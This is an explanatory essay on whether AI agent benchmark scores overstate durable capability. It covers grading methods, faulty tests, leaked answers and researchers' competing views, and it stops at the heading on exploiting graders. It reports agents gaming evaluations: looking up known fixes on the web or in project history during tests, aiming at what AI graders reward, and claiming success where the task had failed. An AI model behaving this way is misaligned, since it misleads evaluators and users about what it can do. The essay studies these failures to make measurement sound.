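# Whether benchmark progress in AI agents overstates durable capability, and how to judge it

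## Agents, benchmarks and what "durable" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the set and report one number, usually the percentage of tasks it got right, to compare it with competing and earlier models. Between 2024 and 2026, scores on benchmarks for reasoning and AI agents rose so fast that some of the hardest tests stopped distinguishing between the best models within about a year of publication. Few researchers doubt that the systems improved, but they disagree about how much of the improvement users can rely on. A system that passes a task in a laboratory's test may not pass it again the next day, when the request is phrased differently, inside a real business, or after the software around it has changed.

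These systems start from a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it try an approach, check it and drop it if it fails. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind a family of puzzle tests, wrote that the world was only one year into using reasoning models, and ranked their arrival with the invention of the language model.

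An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or files. The model only produces text. Software called the harness, or scaffold, turns that text into actions. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another.

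### One task, from instruction to mark

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Each begins with an issue, a written report of a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The benchmark is called "Verified" because 93 software developers checked the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, with three reviewing each task. The research institute Epoch AI documents its own runs of the benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified*, with enough detail to follow a task from start to finish.

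Suppose the issue reports that a website lets people log in with the password field empty. Epoch puts the project's code into a bare, isolated Linux container with no network connection. It deletes the project's history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the fix a human programmer wrote. The model then receives an opening message with the text of the issue, the location of the code, a list of tools, a token limit and an instruction not to change the tests.

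The harness then runs a loop. The model writes some reasoning and one action, such as a command to list the login files. The harness runs the command and sends back the output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and the model chooses its next action. It might open the login file, find that the code never checks for a missing password, add the check, and run the project's tests to see whether anything broke. The run ends when the model submits its work or goes over its budget, which Epoch sets at 2 million tokens of fresh reading and writing. If the model goes over budget, the harness takes the code as it stands.

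The score comes from unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns. The agent does not see the tests used for scoring. In the login example, one test would try an empty password and another a missing one, and the site must refuse both. To pass, the repair has to fix the failing tests without breaking any that worked before. There is no partial credit, and nobody reads the code.

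Epoch's score, known as pass@1, is the share of tasks the agent passes with one run per task. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, so 387 passes make 80% and one task moves the score by about a fifth of a point. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 in later releases, so two scores published under the same benchmark name may cover slightly different sets of tasks. The effect is small. Epoch's omission raises a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if the model solved all 484 tasks and would have failed the other 16.

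### Three ways of grading

Code tests of this kind are fast and cheap, and they normally give the same result every time. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems, is graded in a similar way. The model submits a small Python function that returns its answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. But a test accepts only the solutions that its writer foresaw. An agent that renames a function while fixing a bug may write sound code and still fail, because the test calls the function by its old name. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs on the command line, found a similar problem in a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests look in one particular place. Errors like these lower scores. Anthropic tells engineers that when a leading model scores 0% over many runs of a task,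 the task is more likely to be at fault than the model.

A final-state check grades the result an agent leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may announce success when the airline's database holds no reservation, so the grader ignores the announcement and queries the database. WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, confirms in this way that an order exists, and OSWorld, which gives the agent a whole desktop computer, inspects files, settings and databases after the run. The agent can reach the result by any route, but somebody has to decide beforehand which result is right. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one, but Anthropic was judging its own model, and the airline might disagree. The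 grade depended on whose interests the agent was meant to serve, which a database query can't determine.

Much useful work can't be checked with a test or a database entry. For a research report or a reply to an angry customer, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a second model mark the work against it. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund conversation includes whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answers on the policy it had looked up. This method works for tasks with many good answers, but it costs more than checking with code, can give the same work different marks on different runs, and needs regular comparison with human experts' marks. An agent may also learn to aim for high marks from the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI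 released in November 2026. He judged it very good at pursuing what an AI grader rates highly, which might not be what the user meant. This is his impression, and he offers no measurement for it.

Benchmarks often combine grading methods. A refund task can require that the database show the refund, that the conversation take at most ten turns and that a second model approve the tone. The developer must then decide whether the agent has to meet all three requirements or reach a weighted total, and that choice can change the score even when the agent stays the same. People can also grade the work, though they are slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an early case, the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to human contestants.

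### The headline gains

Discussions of recent progress often cite two benchmarks besides SWE-bench Verified. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. People find these puzzles manageable, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose most difficult problems take a specialist days. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, put the best score at Tier 4's launch at about 5%. The latest figures for both benchmarks come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

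| Benchmark | Skill | Earlier score | Later score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real Python projects | 40% | Over 80%, one year later | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solving novel puzzles | 24%, best contest entry, November 2025 | 95.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC Prize; OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025, original set | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected set | QbitAI; OpenAI |

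None of the rows is a clean before-and-after comparison. Anthropic gives the coding gain as a round figure, without naming models or months, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In the ARC-AGI-2 row, the 24% is the winning score in an open contest with 1,455 teams, while the 95.0% is OpenAI's figure for a commercial model at its best setting, so the row exaggerates how fast any one kind of system improved. OpenAI's table also lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%, so the rise was not limited to one company.

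The mathematics row covers two versions of the test. On the original problems, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public and do not count towards scores, so the 97.6% score corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41. Progress was still quick on the corrected set alone, where OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0%.

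Newer models arrived in November 2026 without headline scores on any of the three. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ten benchmarks, none of them in the table above, and the launch graphs that Mowshowitz lists for GPT-6.2 Astra also omit the three. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used and found that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. Models had passed 80% on 27 of the 52, and 60% of the other 25 dated from 2025. Scores on the replacements are lower. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the mathematics benchmark, has 42.8% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 in Journal du Net's table.

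Deveci and Ataman write that when scores fall on a new test, the new test may be harder, or the old scores may have come partly from training data that contained the old test. For most benchmarks, they say, nobody knows which explanation is right.

### Four parts of durable capability

An agent's capability is durable if it is repeatable, robust to changed conditions, transferable to real work and lasting over time. An agent can score high on a benchmark and lack any one of these qualities.

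An agent's ability is not repeatable if it issues a refund correctly in a test but refuses the identical request the next morning. Harnesses usually choose each token with some randomness, so a model's work varies from run to run. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them were the same. One run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch's own harness, so chance may not explain all of the difference.

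Robustness is whether an agent can still do the same job when conditions change. A coding agent might fix the empty-password bug when the report names the faulty file but fail when a customer writes only that strangers are getting into her account. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro, a reasoning model, still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The question happens to work as a trick, and people fall for it too. Epoch AI also wrote that such lapses are getting harder to find and that the systems will probably catch most of them in longer work.

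A coding agent can also pass every test but fail to transfer its ability to the job, producing a change that the project's owners reject because it duplicates an existing function or tidies files that nobody mentioned. OpenAI evidently had this in mind when it ran GPT-6 Astra on an earlier edition of FrontierCode, since it added instructions to avoid unrelated cleanup and reuse existing code, with "clean, mergeable code" as the goal. Users have made similar complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz found most of the feedback negative, because the model solved extremely hard problems and then misjudged what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that more work was needed to make the new models nice to work with.

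The fourth part is performance over time. An agent that answers questions about a company's travel policy perfectly in March may give wrong answers in June because the policy has changed, or because the developer has switched to a new model that is better at most tasks but worse at this one. Anthropic advises continuously testing the agent on a set of tasks it already passes, so that any drop from nearly 100% gives a warning.

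Test material also ages. On ExploitBench, where the task is to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Concerned that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the result, the company built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer set may also be harder. Either way, Astra scored far higher than Sol on recent vulnerabilities, but its perfect score on the original test was a poor guide to how well it could attack this summer's software.

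A pass rate is an average over many tasks, usually run once each, under one set of conditions and on one date. Suppose two agents each score 80% on ten tasks. The first succeeds at the same eight every time and never at the other two, while the second has an 80% chance at each of the ten. An employer could give the first agent those eight tasks and check its work now and then, but would have to check everything the second one did. The pass rate also leaves out what happens when an agent fails. A refund agent that gets stuck and asks a colleague for help receives the same zero as one that pays the wrong customer.

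## What each side of the debate claims

Researchers draw different conclusions from the same rising scores. Some think the gains are real and that tests may even understate them. Others accept the gains but think agents are still not dependable enough to be useful. A smaller group thinks the models have mostly become better at tests. Several people in the debate changed their minds between late 2025 and late 2026, so the date of each statement matters.

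### Real, and perhaps understated

A single benchmark saturates too quickly to show a trend over several years. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, nearly 40 at launch, into one scale of general capability. The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. For a companion index of mathematics questions, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance of a correct answer as

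P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a question with a = 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, a model one unit better has 73%, and a model two units better has 88%. The capabilities index uses a curve of the same S shape to link a model's index value with its expected score on each benchmark. The units have no natural size, so Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

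Epoch AI found that the best score on this scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, against 6 for models without reasoning. In its table of scores, GPT-4 had 126.2 points in March 2023, and the best model thirteen months later was only 1.4 points ahead, well inside the margin of error. GPT-5 had 150 points in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 ten months later.

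Epoch tested whether the speed-up depended on one index or one way of drawing the line. It fitted eight curves to the early data from four measures and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, generally gave the best forecast on three measures: the capabilities index, the mathematics index and the time horizons of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. The reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

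The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such tight limits, and adds that it had only about a year of earlier data. Those who think tests understate ability can argue that the limits hide what models could do with more room, while sceptics can argue that gains appear only where developers have trained for them. Running the same tasks with more attempts and with tools would help to test these explanations. GPT-6 Astra's jump on interactive puzzles under a second harness shows that such changes can reveal much more ability, at least on some tests.

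Epoch AI concedes that its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. The essay *General capability* compares Epoch's capability index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. If points are worth different amounts at the top of the index than lower down, a faster rise in points need not mean a faster rise in ability. Epoch also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work on the method and took part in it.

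In the newest claim of this kind, METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Forecasts are another part of the case. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader objected that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so the 14% forecast meant about two solved problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them.

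Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute also underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters did better on 2025, though. Epoch AI judged the median forecast basically right on FrontierMath, fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. So experts have often underestimated benchmark progress, but not always. Their underestimates are also little evidence of durable capability, because a model may pass a test sooner than expected and still lack the skill the test is meant to measure.

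### Real but incomplete

*New Paper*, an early 2026 article by the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the fullest argument for this position. They start from what people expect of a reliable colleague, who does the job the same way each time, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure and makes mistakes that others can repair. An average success rate measures none of these qualities. Their tests showed that accuracy had improved substantially over 18 months but reliability only modestly. They tentatively conclude that unreliability may be one reason agents have changed the economy slowly despite breaking benchmark records.

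They also discuss two ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures involves judgement, although they made it before running the experiments, and reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply to the second objection that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences needs to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. A refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day gets ten wrong every day at 99%, and somebody would have to look for them. At 99.9% it gets one wrong a day. At 99.999% it gets one wrong about every hundred days, and nobody would need to know in advance which request would fail.

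It remains unclear how fast agents will become reliable. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues instead expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Neither assumption has much evidence yet, and the forecast depends more on which one is used than on any current score.

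Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the same mismatch to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said models did very well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. He suspected that developers choose training tasks with the evaluations in mind. He compared the models to a student who practises for programming contests for ten thousand hours and wins them, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for a hundred.

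The economic premise is the weakest part of the case, because unreliability is not the only thing that slows adoption. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*, cites a Microsoft report showing that only 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Firms that have not tried agents can't benefit much from them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also notes that forecasters underestimated revenue growth for 2025 while getting the benchmarks about right. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean that agents are reliable, however, because customers may pay for a tool whose work they still have to check.

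Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, held a stronger version of this position and then gave much of it up. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he thought artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do. He also expected "the year of agents" to take a decade. His standard for agents was demanding. Willison (2025) quotes him describing an agent as something like an employee or intern you would hire to work with you.

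By January 2026 Andrej Karpathy was giving most of his programming to agents. The Decoder reported that he thought the coding agents Claude and Codex had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December. A month later, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he described an agent that built a video dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still thought that agents needed human direction. He joined Anthropic, which sells Claude, in May, about five months after he changed his mind. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that many others also changed their views.

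His reversal concerned programming, and an agent that could replace an intern is harder to build. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his view in October 2026 that most professionals still see only modest gains, while a small group sees almost vertical progress. He also worried that thousands of agents working together produce more than people can review.

### Largely an artefact of the tests

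In spring 2025, the founder of a start-up that uses language models to find security flaws in large programs made the sceptical case from his own experience. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had brought a clear improvement. Later Claude models brought two small gains, but no other new release made a significant difference to the firm's private tests or to the number of flaws its developers found, even as public benchmark scores kept rising. Founders in other industries told him much the same.

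He offered several explanations. Developers have strong reasons to inflate their scores and face almost no legal risk in doing so, though he doubted that cheating accounted for everything. Most benchmarks resemble school exams, with short, self-contained questions, while his product had to work with a codebase too large for the model to read at once. He also suspected that developers had trained the models to sound clever in conversation, because they kept reporting "potential" problems that attackers couldn't exploit, even when he asked only for exploitable flaws.

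Readers raised two good objections. One pointed out that the search company Kagi tested models on private questions and got a ranking much like those from public benchmarks, which is hard to explain by leaked answers. The other did the same kind of security work and had seen the same pattern, but his team could not tell whether the newer reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts. If they needed different prompts, the private tests had understated their ability.

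The founder's complaint about his own field, security, may have been accurate in early 2025, but it is no longer a good guide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) cites signs that AI is finding software vulnerabilities at scale. His more general point, that test scores may not reflect how useful a product is, doesn't depend on security work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, often appear on this side, but they make a different claim. Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well close to their training data and fail unpredictably away from it. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not acquire a working model of the physical world, and that making it bigger won't help. Both could be right about the limits of the method even if every benchmark score were accurate. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2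 beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. This weakens LeCun's argument but doesn't settle the question, because a simulation is much more orderly than a real environment such as a kitchen.

### Common ground and competing predictions

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Epoch AI, whose index supports the most optimistic reading, says AI systems obviously don't always "just work" on practical tasks from start to finish. In its informal test with a piece of flat-pack furniture, the best models matched about 40% of the parts to the right step in the manual. Results on its benchmark EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game, suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy has improved quickly, and the security founder never denied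 the improvement he saw in 2024. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026, a phrase for systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether agents' gains extend beyond the tasks they are tested on. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether general methods, such as more computing power and more training by trial and error, will improve agents across the board, or whether developers will have to work on each weakness separately. Optimists expect the general methods to be enough, while sceptics think they mostly raise scores on whatever developers choose to measure.

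The table lists the results each position would predict for five checks. Few of the people named above have stated predictions in this form, so most entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Check | Real, perhaps understated | Real but incomplete | Largely an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task | Success on every attempt rises about as fast as the single-run score | Single-run scores rise faster than success on every attempt | Repeated success on well-known public tasks, much less on private ones |
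| Change the conditions | Small losses, which shrink with each generation | Losses persist even when the meaning of the request stays the same | Newer models lose most of their lead over older ones |
| Lengthen the task | Manageable length keeps growing, and better harnesses add more | Length grows at 50% success but stays short at 99% | Growth is confined to tasks like those used in training |
| Ask people to accept the work | Acceptance follows scores upwards, with some delay | Acceptance rises slowly, and people still have to check | Acceptance barely changes from one model to the next |
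| Test again later | Good results on newly written tasks | Good averages, with unexpected failures on tasks that used to work | Scores collapse on new tasks and recover once those become public |

Lower scores on a new test do not by themselves support the sceptics, because the new test may be harder. It is better to compare an older and a newer model on the same fresh material. When OpenAI moved from ExploitBench's old vulnerabilities to recent ones, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both did much worse, as the sceptics would expect. The sceptics would also expect Astra's lead over Sol to shrink, but it grew from 21.5 points to 33.5.

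## Check that the score was earned

Every check in that table starts from a score, which may already be wrong. The test may fail good work or pass bad work. The model may have been trained on the answer or found it online during the test. The agent may have exploited a flaw in the grading to pass without doing the task. Faulty grading can raise or lower a score, while leaked answers and exploits raise it.

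### Faulty grading

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results. The audit covered the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

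The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that accept only one way of writing the repair. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. A further 18.8% had tests for work the issue doesn't request. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three faults, but the model sees a description of only one. Models often repaired that one and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems. Tests like these are normal in software projects, where a programmer writes them to check one particular fix for colleagues who have already discussed it, but they are a poor way to judge a model that has read only the issue.

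The audit sets a rough ceiling on scores. It found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved all the tasks except the flawed ones would score about 84%. If a developer announces 90%, that means 450 passes, but only about 418 tasks are sound, so at least 32 of the passes must come from flawed tasks.

A score well above 84% therefore needs explaining, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a flawed test rejects only some correct answers. A model that follows a project's naming habits might choose the name get_annotation on its own, and one that reads the surrounding SymPy code might notice all three faults. A score below 84% can also include passes that the model didn't earn. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about 6 points. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it knew from the project's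 release notes about an option that the tests required but the task never explicitly requested.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient are more likely to be in tasks that models pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, cites earlier research which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair, and that about 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

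After the audit, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both figures leave out any faults that the filter missed.

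Of these faults, weak tests raise scores because they pass incomplete work, while strict tests and vague or misleading instructions fail good work. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, about 24% of the benchmark still has a fault that can fail a sound repair, which puts the ceiling at about 76%, a score the best models had already exceeded.

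The airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, has only 50 tasks but contains both kinds of error. Princeton University's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the errors individually. In one task, the answer key requires the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do, so an agent that follows the policy fails. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while holding two, when the grader accepts only one of them.

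Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, corrected the answer keys and filled in the missing details. GPT-5's score, averaged over three runs, rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it from last to first among the three models tested. Part of the rise probably came from the clearer instructions, which made some tasks easier as well as fairer. A real customer might say "the credit card", and a good agent would ask which one. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since repaired tasks in the airline section and two other sections, using many corrections from outside users.

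The airline section was also too generous. In 38% of its tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent passes if it leaves the database as it was. Zhu and colleagues found that a program that does nothing scores 38%, while an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

Mathematics benchmarks have wrong answer keys too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. People then checked them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The human check was essential because several models can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who trusted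 them could replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Some faults appear only after release, or only on certain machines. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section stopped working when those sites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these broken tasks lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 4.7% of the agent failures it examined to broken tasks, including some that sent agents to search engines that no longer worked.

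Evaluators usually check a grader by running a known correct solution through it, but this can miss some faults. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on single jobs and on streams of jobs, ten tasks produced 153 zeros unrelated to the agents' work, because the graders needed a testing program that was missing from the machine the agent had just used. One of these tasks had passed the check with its known correct solution and still produced 50 of the false zeros. Evaluators also need to read a sample of failed attempts, and a sample of passes to catch lenient tests.

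### Leaked answers

The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and AI developers train models on public code, so a model's training data may have included the issue, the repair and the release notes. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received the official repair and had up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A second model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

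All three models remembered some tasks in detail. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one after seeing a short extract from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a task's description and fix when given only its ID number. OpenAI also says that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, but it doesn't say by how much, so the audit establishes that the answers leaked but not how many points to subtract from a score.

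Keeping the tasks private lowers the risk. OpenAI ran the same test on SWE-bench Pro, whose public tasks also come from existing projects, and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of them. That access can't explain the high scores on the corrected version, because the first model to lead it was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on the easier three tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

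Leaks can also come from the harness. Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* records that the maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 after finding that its harness gave the model worked examples from the test. A scan of the model's training data would not have found this leak, since the examples were in the agent's instructions.

An agent with internet access can also find the answer during the test. A bug from 2023 usually has a public repair by 2026, and the agent's copy of the project may include later history that contains the repair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports measurements by the programming company Cursor of how often agents use these routes. Cursor built an AI auditor that read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful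 attempts, the model had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. It found the repair on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%.

Cursor then deleted the history and cut off the internet, except for the sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. Cursor sells coding agents and competes with Anthropic, but commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for a result that reflects badly on its own product.

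The score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. At 87.1%, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks, and it had looked up the repair in about 400 of them. With those routes closed, it passed about 103 fewer. On these figures, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without help.

Two details support Jain's reading that the drop came from losing access to the answers, not to documentation. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point under the same restrictions, so the tasks seem to need little from the internet apart from the answers. The restrictions also lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, just under the 76% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. The exact size of the drop depends on the prompt, though. Jain notes that agents tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

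Lookup affects comparisons between models as well as single scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with the lookup routes open and by 6.0 with them closed, both on the highest effort setting. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from Opus 4.8 looking things up more often or more effectively. Closing the routes made less difference to OpenAI's models on their top setting, lowering GPT-5.5's score by 3.4 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

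Other evaluators besides Cursor have seen this. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, documents cases of agents finding existing repairs during its own runs. CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways round. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it saw some models copy solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified without network access or later project history, which closes both routes, but a model could still remember a repair.

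An employer would be glad if an agent found an existing fix for a bug. But most bugs in an employer's own code have no published fix, so a score that depends on looking up fixes is weak evidence of how well the agent will repair that code.

### Exploiting the grader

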